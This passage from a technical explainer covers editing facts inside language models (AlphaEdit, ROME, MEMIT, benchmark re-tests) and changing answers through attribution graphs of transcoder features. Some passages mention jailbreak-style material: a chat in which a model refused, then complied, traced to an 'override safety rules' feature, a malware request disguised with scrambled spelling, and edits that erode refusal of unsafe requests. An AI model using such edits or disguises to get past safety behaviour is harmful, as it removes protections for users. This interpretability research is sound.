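Suppose each key has three numbers, and the protected keys are Italy, (1, 0, 0), and Spain, (0, 1, 0). P keeps only the third number. It turns a new key for Atlantis, (0.6, 0, 0.8), into (0, 0, 0.8), and AlphaEdit uses that third number to store the new fact without changing what is stored for Italy and Spain. But if the key for Atlantis were (0.6, 0.8, 0), P would reduce it to zero and AlphaEdit could not store the fact. The method needs directions that the protected keys don't use, and the memory with two capitals has none.

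AlphaEdit's guarantee is also only approximate, because eigenvalues in real models are rarely exactly zero and the method treats those below 0.01 as zero. It covers a sample of keys rather than everything the model knows. Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 CounterFact facts in successive batches of 100. On the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited statements and 94.2% on rewordings, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. However, AlphaEdit's score on similar subjects was 67.9%, down from 89.5% in the unedited model. The results also depend on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6% on the edited statements and 95.5% on rewordings in the same test.

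### A rank-one change beside a labelled neuron

The published recipe for inserting a fact with *LARQL* ignores the layer's other keys, whereas ROME and its successors account for them through C, C₀ or P. The recipe's one advantage is that the new key includes the relation as well as the subject.

A user can undo either kind of edit. *LARQL* stores its edit as a removable patch, and a user can reverse a ROME edit by saving its two lists of numbers and subtracting their product from the weights. Removing an early ROME edit after later ones does not fully remove its influence, because the program computed the later changes with the early one in place. When there is no saved record, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the change to identify the edited layer, and the edited matrix to identify the relation.

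Neither method shows the user what else may change. *LARQL* displays the edges around an entity but doesn't predict how a new neuron will affect them, and ROME has no display of its own, though KnowledgeDebugger supplies one. For ROME, part of the answer is easy to compute. The edit shifts the layer's output for any other key k by

Λ(C⁻¹k_new)ᵀk.

An interface could calculate this for the keys of known facts and list the largest shifts before the user confirms the edit. The calculation would not show how later layers process those shifts, so the interface would also need to run the model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) studies a related use of graphs, in which a knowledge graph helps find an edit's side effects.

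A ROME edit may also be invisible in a graph of labelled neurons. It adds a multiple of Λ to the output vector of every neuron in the layer, so no single neuron represents the new fact. An index of the edited weights could therefore contain no new edge even though the model gives the new answer, which would break the round-trip condition.

### When the model writes its own answer

An edited model can score high on these tests and still give a user the wrong answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) re-tested six editors on questions the models had originally got wrong. Their collection, QAEdit, draws on three established question-and-answer datasets. The table compares the usual test with a more realistic one, for edits made one at a time. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except that the usual test also gives credit for partly correct ones.

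| Model | Editor | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7b | ROME | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Mistral-7b | MEMIT | 85.0 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3-8b | ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3-8b | MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 |

The study's headline average on Llama-2 is lower, at 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. GRACE and WISE, two editors that add separate modules to the model, lower that average with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%.

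Much of the gap comes from a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose that the new answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". A test with teacher forcing supplies the correct tokens so far and asks only for the next one, so a mistake at "Conrad" cannot derail the rest. It also stops when the answer has the right length. Yang and colleagues replaced these conditions one at a time for ROME on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions:

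- With the bare question and teacher forcing, ROME scored 98.5%.
- Adding task instructions before the question reduced this to 93.0%.
- When the model had to continue from its own tokens, the score was 85.1%.
- When a second language model judged whole answers, instead of a program counting matching tokens, it was 78.3%.
- When the model could write on to a natural stopping point, it was 55.6%.

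The last step lowered scores the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, drifted off topic or contradicted it. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as intended, but then added that this date ends at noon on April 2nd. A user would see the wrong text whatever its cause, but the edits may not be responsible for all of it. A base model like Llama-3-8b, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, tends to keep writing after it answers, even without an edit.

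The same objection applies to *LARQL*'s Atlantis demonstration, because the probability of the answer's first token does not show whether the model completes the name or what it writes next.

### Damage from successive edits

People who maintain a model would correct errors as they find them, without restoring the original weights each time. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 edits in sequence. Under realistic testing, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly after being edited with ROME or MEMIT. A plain form of fine-tuning did better, with 53.1%, 45.4% and 22.9% correct on the three models, but only 0.4% to 20.4% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed correct.

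MEMIT worked better when it received all 1,000 edits in a single batch, though the edited Llama-3-8b still answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. In a smaller test with five batches of 20, the first batch worked well until later batches overwrote it, and each new batch was less effective than the one before. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a similar decline in GPT-J over 2,000 edits made one at a time. In that test, ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

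AlphaEdit was designed for this situation, but Yang and colleagues did not include it. The most recent evidence comes from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), which repeated the original experiments and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of edited CounterFact statements for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

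| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

The original result holds up at 2,000 edits. The results at 5,000 edits, in the middle column, are harder to believe. The scores of four different models fell to the level of a coin toss, within a point of one another, and GPT-J then recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits. GPT-J's scores on six general language tasks declined only gradually. A fault in the tests at 5,000 edits would explain this pattern at least as well as real damage, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is genuine.

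The other measurements are a clearer sign of harm. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (1 is a perfect score on both). Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits.

AlphaEdit does not work on every model, either. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen2.5-3B preferred the new answer 99.8% of the time, but Gemma-2-2B preferred it only 45.3% of the time. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this interferes with AlphaEdit's calculation. Phi-3 scored 48.9%, but it had already scored 46.4% before any edits. A working model should clearly favour the true answer at that point, so Phi-3's result may reflect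 a problem with the test more than one with AlphaEdit.

The edited models also often generated incoherent text, a problem that the main scores did not show. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the program that generated the text, but replacing the program fixed only the unedited models' output. They could not establish whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or from the edits.

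All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not carry over to current ones.

### Do the consequences follow?

An edit to one edge can make other edges wrong. If Lionel Messi moves to a club in another country, his league and his place of residence may change too, but his mother does not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test this. It treats a model's knowledge as a graph of fact triples and asks about facts up to two edges away from the edit. Suppose that someone adds Nicholas as a new sibling of the musician Prince:

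- Logical generalisation: Prince must now also be a sibling of Nicholas.
- Composition through the object: Nicholas's profession is now among the professions of Prince's siblings.
- Composition through another subject: Nicholas is now a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it.
- Aliases: the edit also applies to "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: Prince's sister Tyka is still his sibling.
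- Relation specificity: his mother stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that depended on facts the model could produce correctly before the edit. Even so, the weight editors' average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy on aliases was high, at least 86.8% in every setting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL on four of the harder criteria.

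| | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition through the object | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition through another subject | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row is the most worrying, because these answers were right before the edit and only had to stay the same. CounterFact wouldn't detect this damage, since its locality questions are about other subjects. ROME's key may be partly responsible, because it identifies only the subject, so editing the fact about Prince's siblings can affect any answer about Prince. That can't be the whole explanation, because MEND, which uses a trained network to compute weight changes, did no better on this criterion.

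When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models, at least 73% were new errors, such as a wrong name or an answer like "unknown", rather than the old answer persisting. ROME also had more trouble updating the consequences of an edit for well-known subjects, which have more connections to update. On GPT-J, it scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

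Simply putting the new fact into the prompt, with the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by an average of 29 points across the benchmark on LLaMA, and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. This method changes no weights, so it works only while the fact is in the prompt.

Graph editors could help here, because a graph makes many of an edit's consequences explicit. A program could apply rules such as "sibling works both ways", show the user the extra edges that follow, and turn each into its own weight edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to spread edits in roughly this way. Even a single edge would need a separate weight edit for each direction, because ROME and MEMIT store facts in one direction. Editing in the fact that Tim Cook is the chief executive of Apple does not teach the model to name him when someone asks who runs Apple. Making these extra edits one after another would bring back the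 damage from successive editing, so the program should apply them as one batch.

### Direct edits and graph edits compared

| Approach | What the user sees | What an edit alters | Does it last? | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | A fact to replace, without a graph | One or more W_down matrices | Yes, though later edits can erase it | Thousands of edits on several open models, with independent re-tests |
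| Proxy graphs (HNI) | Visual concepts for a class and the relations between them | The classifier's weights, through retraining | Yes | Mostly small image datasets; one small study with an unedited-graph control |
| Labelled-weight graphs (*LARQL*) | Facts as labelled edges, each tied to a neuron | Vectors of chosen neurons in several layers | As a removable patch, or permanently once compiled | Demonstrations by the developers |
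| Feature graphs | Features active on one prompt and their influence on one another | Usually activations; weights in SCAN | Usually for one run; SCAN aims for lasting edits | Mainly changes to features on selected prompts |

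## What can be changed through a graph of active features?

A graph of active features lets a person change a language model's answer to one prompt. In the best-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the active features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The swap changed the activations but not the weights, so it lasted only for that run.

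### Transcoders

A readable graph needs nodes that a person can name. Neurons often make poor nodes, because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A transcoder gets around this by imitating an MLP layer with a much larger set of units, its features, only a few of which are active at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write its computation in two steps:

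z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the input to the MLP layer, z is the list of feature activations, and m̂ is the transcoder's estimate of the layer's output. The function f never returns a negative number, and b_enc and b_dec are constants learned in training. Every feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output. These vectors correspond to a neuron's key and value, but there are often 32 times as many features as numbers in h.

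A sparse autoencoder has the same form as a transcoder but reconstructs the activations it was given, so it shows what the network represents at one point. A transcoder also covers the step from an MLP layer's input to its output, which is needed to graph how one feature leads to another.

Anthropic's graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute the features of layer ℓ from the residual stream x(ℓ):

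a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)).

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ then adds up contributions from that layer's features and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k).

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true output y(ℓ), plus a penalty for active features:

L = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ).

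In the penalty, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, Wᵢ contains all its decoder vectors, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. Training therefore tends to reduce the number of active features more than their strength. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

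Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to many layers, make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. But the shorter graph omits an interaction found with single-layer transcoders, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other through later layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

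Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight version would take about 3,844 hours.

### Building a graph for one prompt

A transcoder's errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model, its top choice for the next token matched the original's only about half the time. To explain a particular answer, they therefore make a corrected substitute that holds for one prompt only, and draw the graph from that:

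1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns (how much each token position takes from the others) and its normalisation factors (the numbers it divides vectors by to keep their size in check).
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, and hold the recorded patterns and factors fixed.
3. Add back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP layer's output. Each of these corrections becomes an error node, which has no label and no incoming edges.
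4. Compute an edge between every pair of nodes that can influence each other.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that matter little to the answer.
6. Group related features by hand.

After the third step, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The corrections force this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer the same way.

Besides the error nodes, the graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

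A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target's input. In full,

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t,

with the sum running over the layers that s writes to before t reads. The vector d(s,ℓ) is what s writes to layer ℓ per unit of activation, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how attention and the residual stream carry a vector from the source's position to the target's. Because step 2 fixed everything in between that could bend the relationship, these effects simply add up.

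Take a feature labelled "say Austin" with encoder vector (1, 2) and a threshold of 4, and ignore normalisation. It has three incoming edges:

- A "Texas" feature at the same position has an activation of 2. Per unit, it writes (0.5, 0) to one earlier layer and (0.3, 0.5) to the next, which makes (0.8, 0.5) in total. The effect per unit is 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8, so the edge is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6.
- A "capital" feature at an earlier position has an activation of 3. Attention delivers (0.2, 0.1) per unit, so the effect per unit is 0.4 and the edge is 1.2.
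- An error node adds 0.2.

The edges add up to 5.0, which is above the threshold, so "say Austin" has an activation of 5.0. If someone sets "Texas" to zero, the total falls to 1.4, which is below the threshold, so "say Austin" switches off even though the "capital" feature still supports it.

Pruning has to take indirect effects into account. Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If the matrix A now holds these shares, the total influence of every node on every other is

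B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A counts direct links, A² paths of two steps, and so on. In the example, "Texas" supplies 72% of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the answer and "Texas" supplies another 10% directly, the total influence of "Texas" is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.46.

By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the answer. This leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. The graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers merge features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, in a prompt about the made-up National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. The model needed only the word's first letter for an acronym, so the researchers treated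 all three features as one node.

Grouping features is a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none produced all the groups they needed. They also put some features with mixed meanings in their groups. One in a "Michael Jordan" group responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both in the graph. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both of the activated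 groups then activate "say Austin". The direct link from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this route.

To test whether the original model works this way, they suppressed one group at a time:

- With "Dallas" suppressed, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, but "say a capital" hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- With "capital" suppressed, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, but "Texas" hardly changed.
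- With "say a capital" suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

To find features that could replace Texas, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This produced a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" group, and turned on the "California" features. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though the ones that weren't US states required a stronger intervention.

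If the model had only the memorised link, changing the state features would have had little effect on its answer. The swap is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step about the state. It also shows that a person can use the graph to predict the result of a change.

The swap did not edit a fact, though. In a graph of facts, a user could redirect the edge from Texas to Houston instead of Austin, but an attribution graph lets a user change only the nodes, not the edges. The strength of an edge comes from the source's activation, the vectors of the two features and the recorded attention, so a user cannot cut the link from "Texas" to "say Austin" while leaving both nodes as they are. Suppressing "say Austin" and turning up features for Houston would change the model's output but not what it has stored about Texas.

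The edit doesn't meet the round-trip condition either. If someone runs the Dallas prompt again without the intervention and draws a new graph, Texas reappears in it.

### Other answers, and how hard to push

Researchers have changed several other behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. The addition example comes from Ameisen and colleagues, and the poem example from Lindsey and colleagues.

| Prompt | Normal output | Features suppressed | New output |
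|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| 36 + 59 | 95 | "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| A couplet whose first line ends "grab it" | Second line ends in "rabbit" | "Rabbit" | Second line ends in "habit" |

The addition graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change when features were suppressed, but not what it would change to. In this graph, one set of features computes the last digit while another estimates the size of the sum. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted only the last digit, as expected from the graph. The new digit was 8, which seems to make sense because 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

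The poem shows that where a feature is changed can matter as much as which feature is changed. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In a related test, the researchers suppressed both and turned on a feature for "green" at one token after another. The final word was affected only when they did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan ahead or because the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

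Other features appear to control whether the model attempts an answer at all. Changing them can make the model respond as if it knew something it doesn't, or as if it didn't know something it does.

Switching a feature off is often not enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations, and to turn on new features far above their usual levels. They suspect that changing a few features captures only part of the mechanism behind them. In the acronym example, reversing the one feature that promotes an "A" in second place had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect required five times that strength. An important-looking node may therefore be relevant even if setting it to zero doesn't change the output.

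They also had to decide where a change should stop. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its effect at each one as the model runs could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, they used constrained patching, which computes the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, holds them at those values, and lets the model run normally after that range. Within the range, one feature's direct effect on another almost has to match the graph, because the same fixed vectors determine both. Ameisen and colleagues therefore give more weight to effects further along the chain, and Lindsey and colleagues consider the model's final output the best test.

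Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, which made it harder to fit the groups to the results. But Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, so their results show that a change can work, but not how well it would work with a range chosen in advance.

### Tools for changing features

Anthropic's transcoders are not public, but anyone can now make similar graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, and a browser version on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features. Researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, have since replicated and extended the method.

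A user of circuit-tracer picks a model and a matching set of transcoders and types a prompt. The program builds a graph by tracing back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and then prunes it. Clicking a node shows what it influences, what influences it, and the passages of text that activate it most strongly. The user can name nodes, pin the important ones to a smaller diagram and combine them into supernodes. The page's web address stores the diagram, so other people can open it and test the same supernodes.

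To change a feature, the user specifies its layer, token position, number and new value. In one example from Hanna and colleagues, the prompt is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the user sets feature 3829 in layer 8, at position 3, to 5.0. The library returns new scores for the next token and new activations for all the features, which show how the change spread. It can also keep a change in place while the model writes a longer text. Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion weights, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools.

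By default, circuit-tracer uses iterative patching, which recalculates the features after every changed layer. This includes knock-on effects that constrained patching leaves out, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate because the program repeatedly translates between features and activations. The same edit can therefore have different effects depending on the patching method.

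*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. The team trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. The transcoder has 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers. Compression cut the storage for the model's recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

The CLT-Forge interface comes closest to letting users edit an attribution graph as a diagram. A user draws clusters of features, connects them with edges, and intervenes on a whole cluster at once, while circuit-tracer calculates the effect in the background. The edges organise the diagram, and Draye and colleagues describe no interventions that add or remove a connection inside the model. They evaluate how well the library trains transcoders and how efficiently it runs, but they don't measure how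 often changing a cluster has the effect a user wants.

### Graphs of whole conversations

A graph with separate nodes for every token becomes unmanageable in a long conversation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) instead uses one set of features for each turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. The method averages the model's activations over all the tokens in a turn and trains a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Details that vary from word to word mostly cancel out, while the topic and tone remain. With four layers and 128 active features per layer for each turn, a ten-turn conversation totaling 250 tokens gives about 5,000 nodes, compared with 128,000 if each token had its own set of features.

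They used this to examine a 14-turn conversation from a public collection of chats, in which the AI model first refused the user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They built the graph by running the conversation through Qwen-2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model that did not write the original replies. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, from which they selected a small part by hand. In that part, a feature for repetitive text traced back to one for attempts to override safety rules, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they tried the same with ordinary token features, the path led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", neither of which explains the outcome.

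Another test used a 12-paragraph system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and eight questions, each meant to make one particular paragraph relevant. That paragraph's share of the influence on the answer was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For instance, a multiplication problem raised the share of the paragraph about showing one's working from 6.2% to 7.0%. A difference that small would be hard to spot in the graph for a single question.

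Der and colleagues also intervened on features in 300 other conversations. They increased a feature's activation throughout one turn and measured the response of a feature connected to it in the graph. The response almost always had the predicted sign, but its size matched the prediction less closely in longer conversations. These experiments are evidence that the edges describe how the model's features affect each other, but they did not test whether a user could improve a conversation by changing a feature in an earlier turn.

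### Removing features from a classifier

A change to activations can apply to every input if a program repeats it each time the network runs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2025), which first appeared a year before Anthropic's graphs, used this to correct a classifier. In its method, SHIFT, a person judges which features in the classifier's circuit are irrelevant to the task, and the program switches them off. In the paper's test, the classifier generalised better after people removed features tied to gender. Marks and colleagues also retrained the classifier with those features still off, which lets it rely more on the remaining clues.

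With SHIFT, as with HNI's edits to image classifiers, a person finds a misleading clue and removes it. HNI needs retraining to pass the correction on, but SHIFT can switch features off without retraining. The person still has to judge whether a feature is irrelevant from the text that activates it, which may be easy for gendered words but much harder for a feature that mixes gender with something the task needs.

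In sparse feature circuits, unlike Anthropic's graphs, the nodes usually come from sparse autoencoders and the edges are estimated from gradients. According to Hanna and colleagues, these estimates are quick to compute but less accurate than edges between transcoder features. The earlier software also needed a set of example prompts and a measure of success for each behaviour, whereas circuit-tracer needs a single prompt.

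Marks and colleagues automated part of this work by finding thousands of circuits for behaviours that a program had picked out. One circuit in *Sparse Feature Circuits* predicts the word "to" using two features. The first is active after words that can take an infinitive, and the second is active on the objects of verbs or prepositions.

Later work has used such graphs more to explain models than to correct them. Draye and colleagues note that few applications of cross-layer transcoders have been published so far. The two examples they give, a study of how a model compares numbers and one of how models handle several languages, both aim to explain a model.

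### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The Dallas example is therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what a user should expect from a new prompt.

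Many of the failures involve attention. The graph shows what information attention moved between positions, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature for text following "(B)" was active. The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, so a user who wanted to change that decision would have no node to edit. The tests described above also kept attention patterns fixed while features changed, so they could miss effects caused by redirecting attention. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that also trace attention, using methods from the OpenMOSS research group.

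Error nodes are another obstacle. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

A graph also shows only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer about someone it knows only by name, the graph leaves out the important event, which is that the "can't answer" features were suppressed. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" finds such features by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person, Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features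 that are active for at least one of them. This works only if the user already suspects what is missing.

A graph that held for all prompts would be more useful for lasting edits. Ameisen and colleagues tried to build one from only the fixed connections between features, without the activations. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, and some linked features that were never active together. The results became readable when they kept only features involved in adding two-digit numbers, a task narrow enough for them to check every case.

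Features can also be too specific for the change a user wants to make. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature responded to only some, and features in larger transcoders tended to be narrower still. A user who finds such a feature in one graph and switches it off everywhere might stop the model from saying "during" in that sentence, but other features would still produce the word elsewhere.

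## Does locating a fact help to change it?

Knowing where a language model seems to store a fact has helped little in choosing which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed this for causal tracing, the method used to choose ROME's layer. Two studies from 2026 use attribution graphs to locate facts more finely. One, *SCAN*, edits through the features it finds and scores far higher than other editors after 1,000 edits, but its tests don't show how much of the gain comes from the graph.

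### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for the activations that carry a fact through the network. It compares three runs of one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one saved activation back in its place and let the model continue from there.

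The tracing effect of an activation h is the probability it recovers:

effect(h) = P(Seattle, with noise and h restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

In an example from Hase and colleagues, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.5, that would recover 0.499 of the 0.922 lost, or 54%.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the contributions of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention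 later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

It seems natural to edit the layers that tracing identifies. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested this by running its editing method, ROME, at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they generalized best to rewordings at layer 18, which is within the range that tracing had identified.

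### A test fact by fact

The layer where tracing locates a fact can match the best layer for editing it on average, even if the two differ for every individual fact. For example, tracing might locate one fact at layer 3 and another at layer 17, an average of 10, while an editor works best at layer 10 for both.

Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing for each fact separately. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. Many of these facts seemed to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edit successfully, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to replace each fact at nine different layers and scored every edit by

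rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raised it from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5.

If location mattered, edits should have worked best at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

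ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so failures there probably account for most of the variation behind these percentages. That leaves little for tracing to explain. Scores on rewordings varied more within each layer, but tracing was hardly more useful for explaining them. Layer choice explained 27.9% of the variation in those scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

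Tracing may be a good guide to some other kind of edit, even if it is a poor guide to inserting a false answer. Hase and colleagues tried several other edits, including erasing a fact (lowering the probability of the right answer) and amplifying it. They also tried "fact forcing", which trains the model to give the right answer even when noise hides the subject. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it closely resembles causal tracing. The table shows the percentage of variation in rewrite scores that each factor explained.

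| Change | Editor | Tracing alone | Layer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 1.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Erase the fact | ROME | 1.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Amplify the fact | ROME | 2.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning of five layers | 10.0 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The last row shows the best result for tracing across all the combinations of task and editor tested, where it added only 3.2 points. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for a different way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It was the same for the 74 facts that tracing had placed most clearly in a few layers. These experiments used short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models could behave differently.

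### Why the edited layer need not hold the fact

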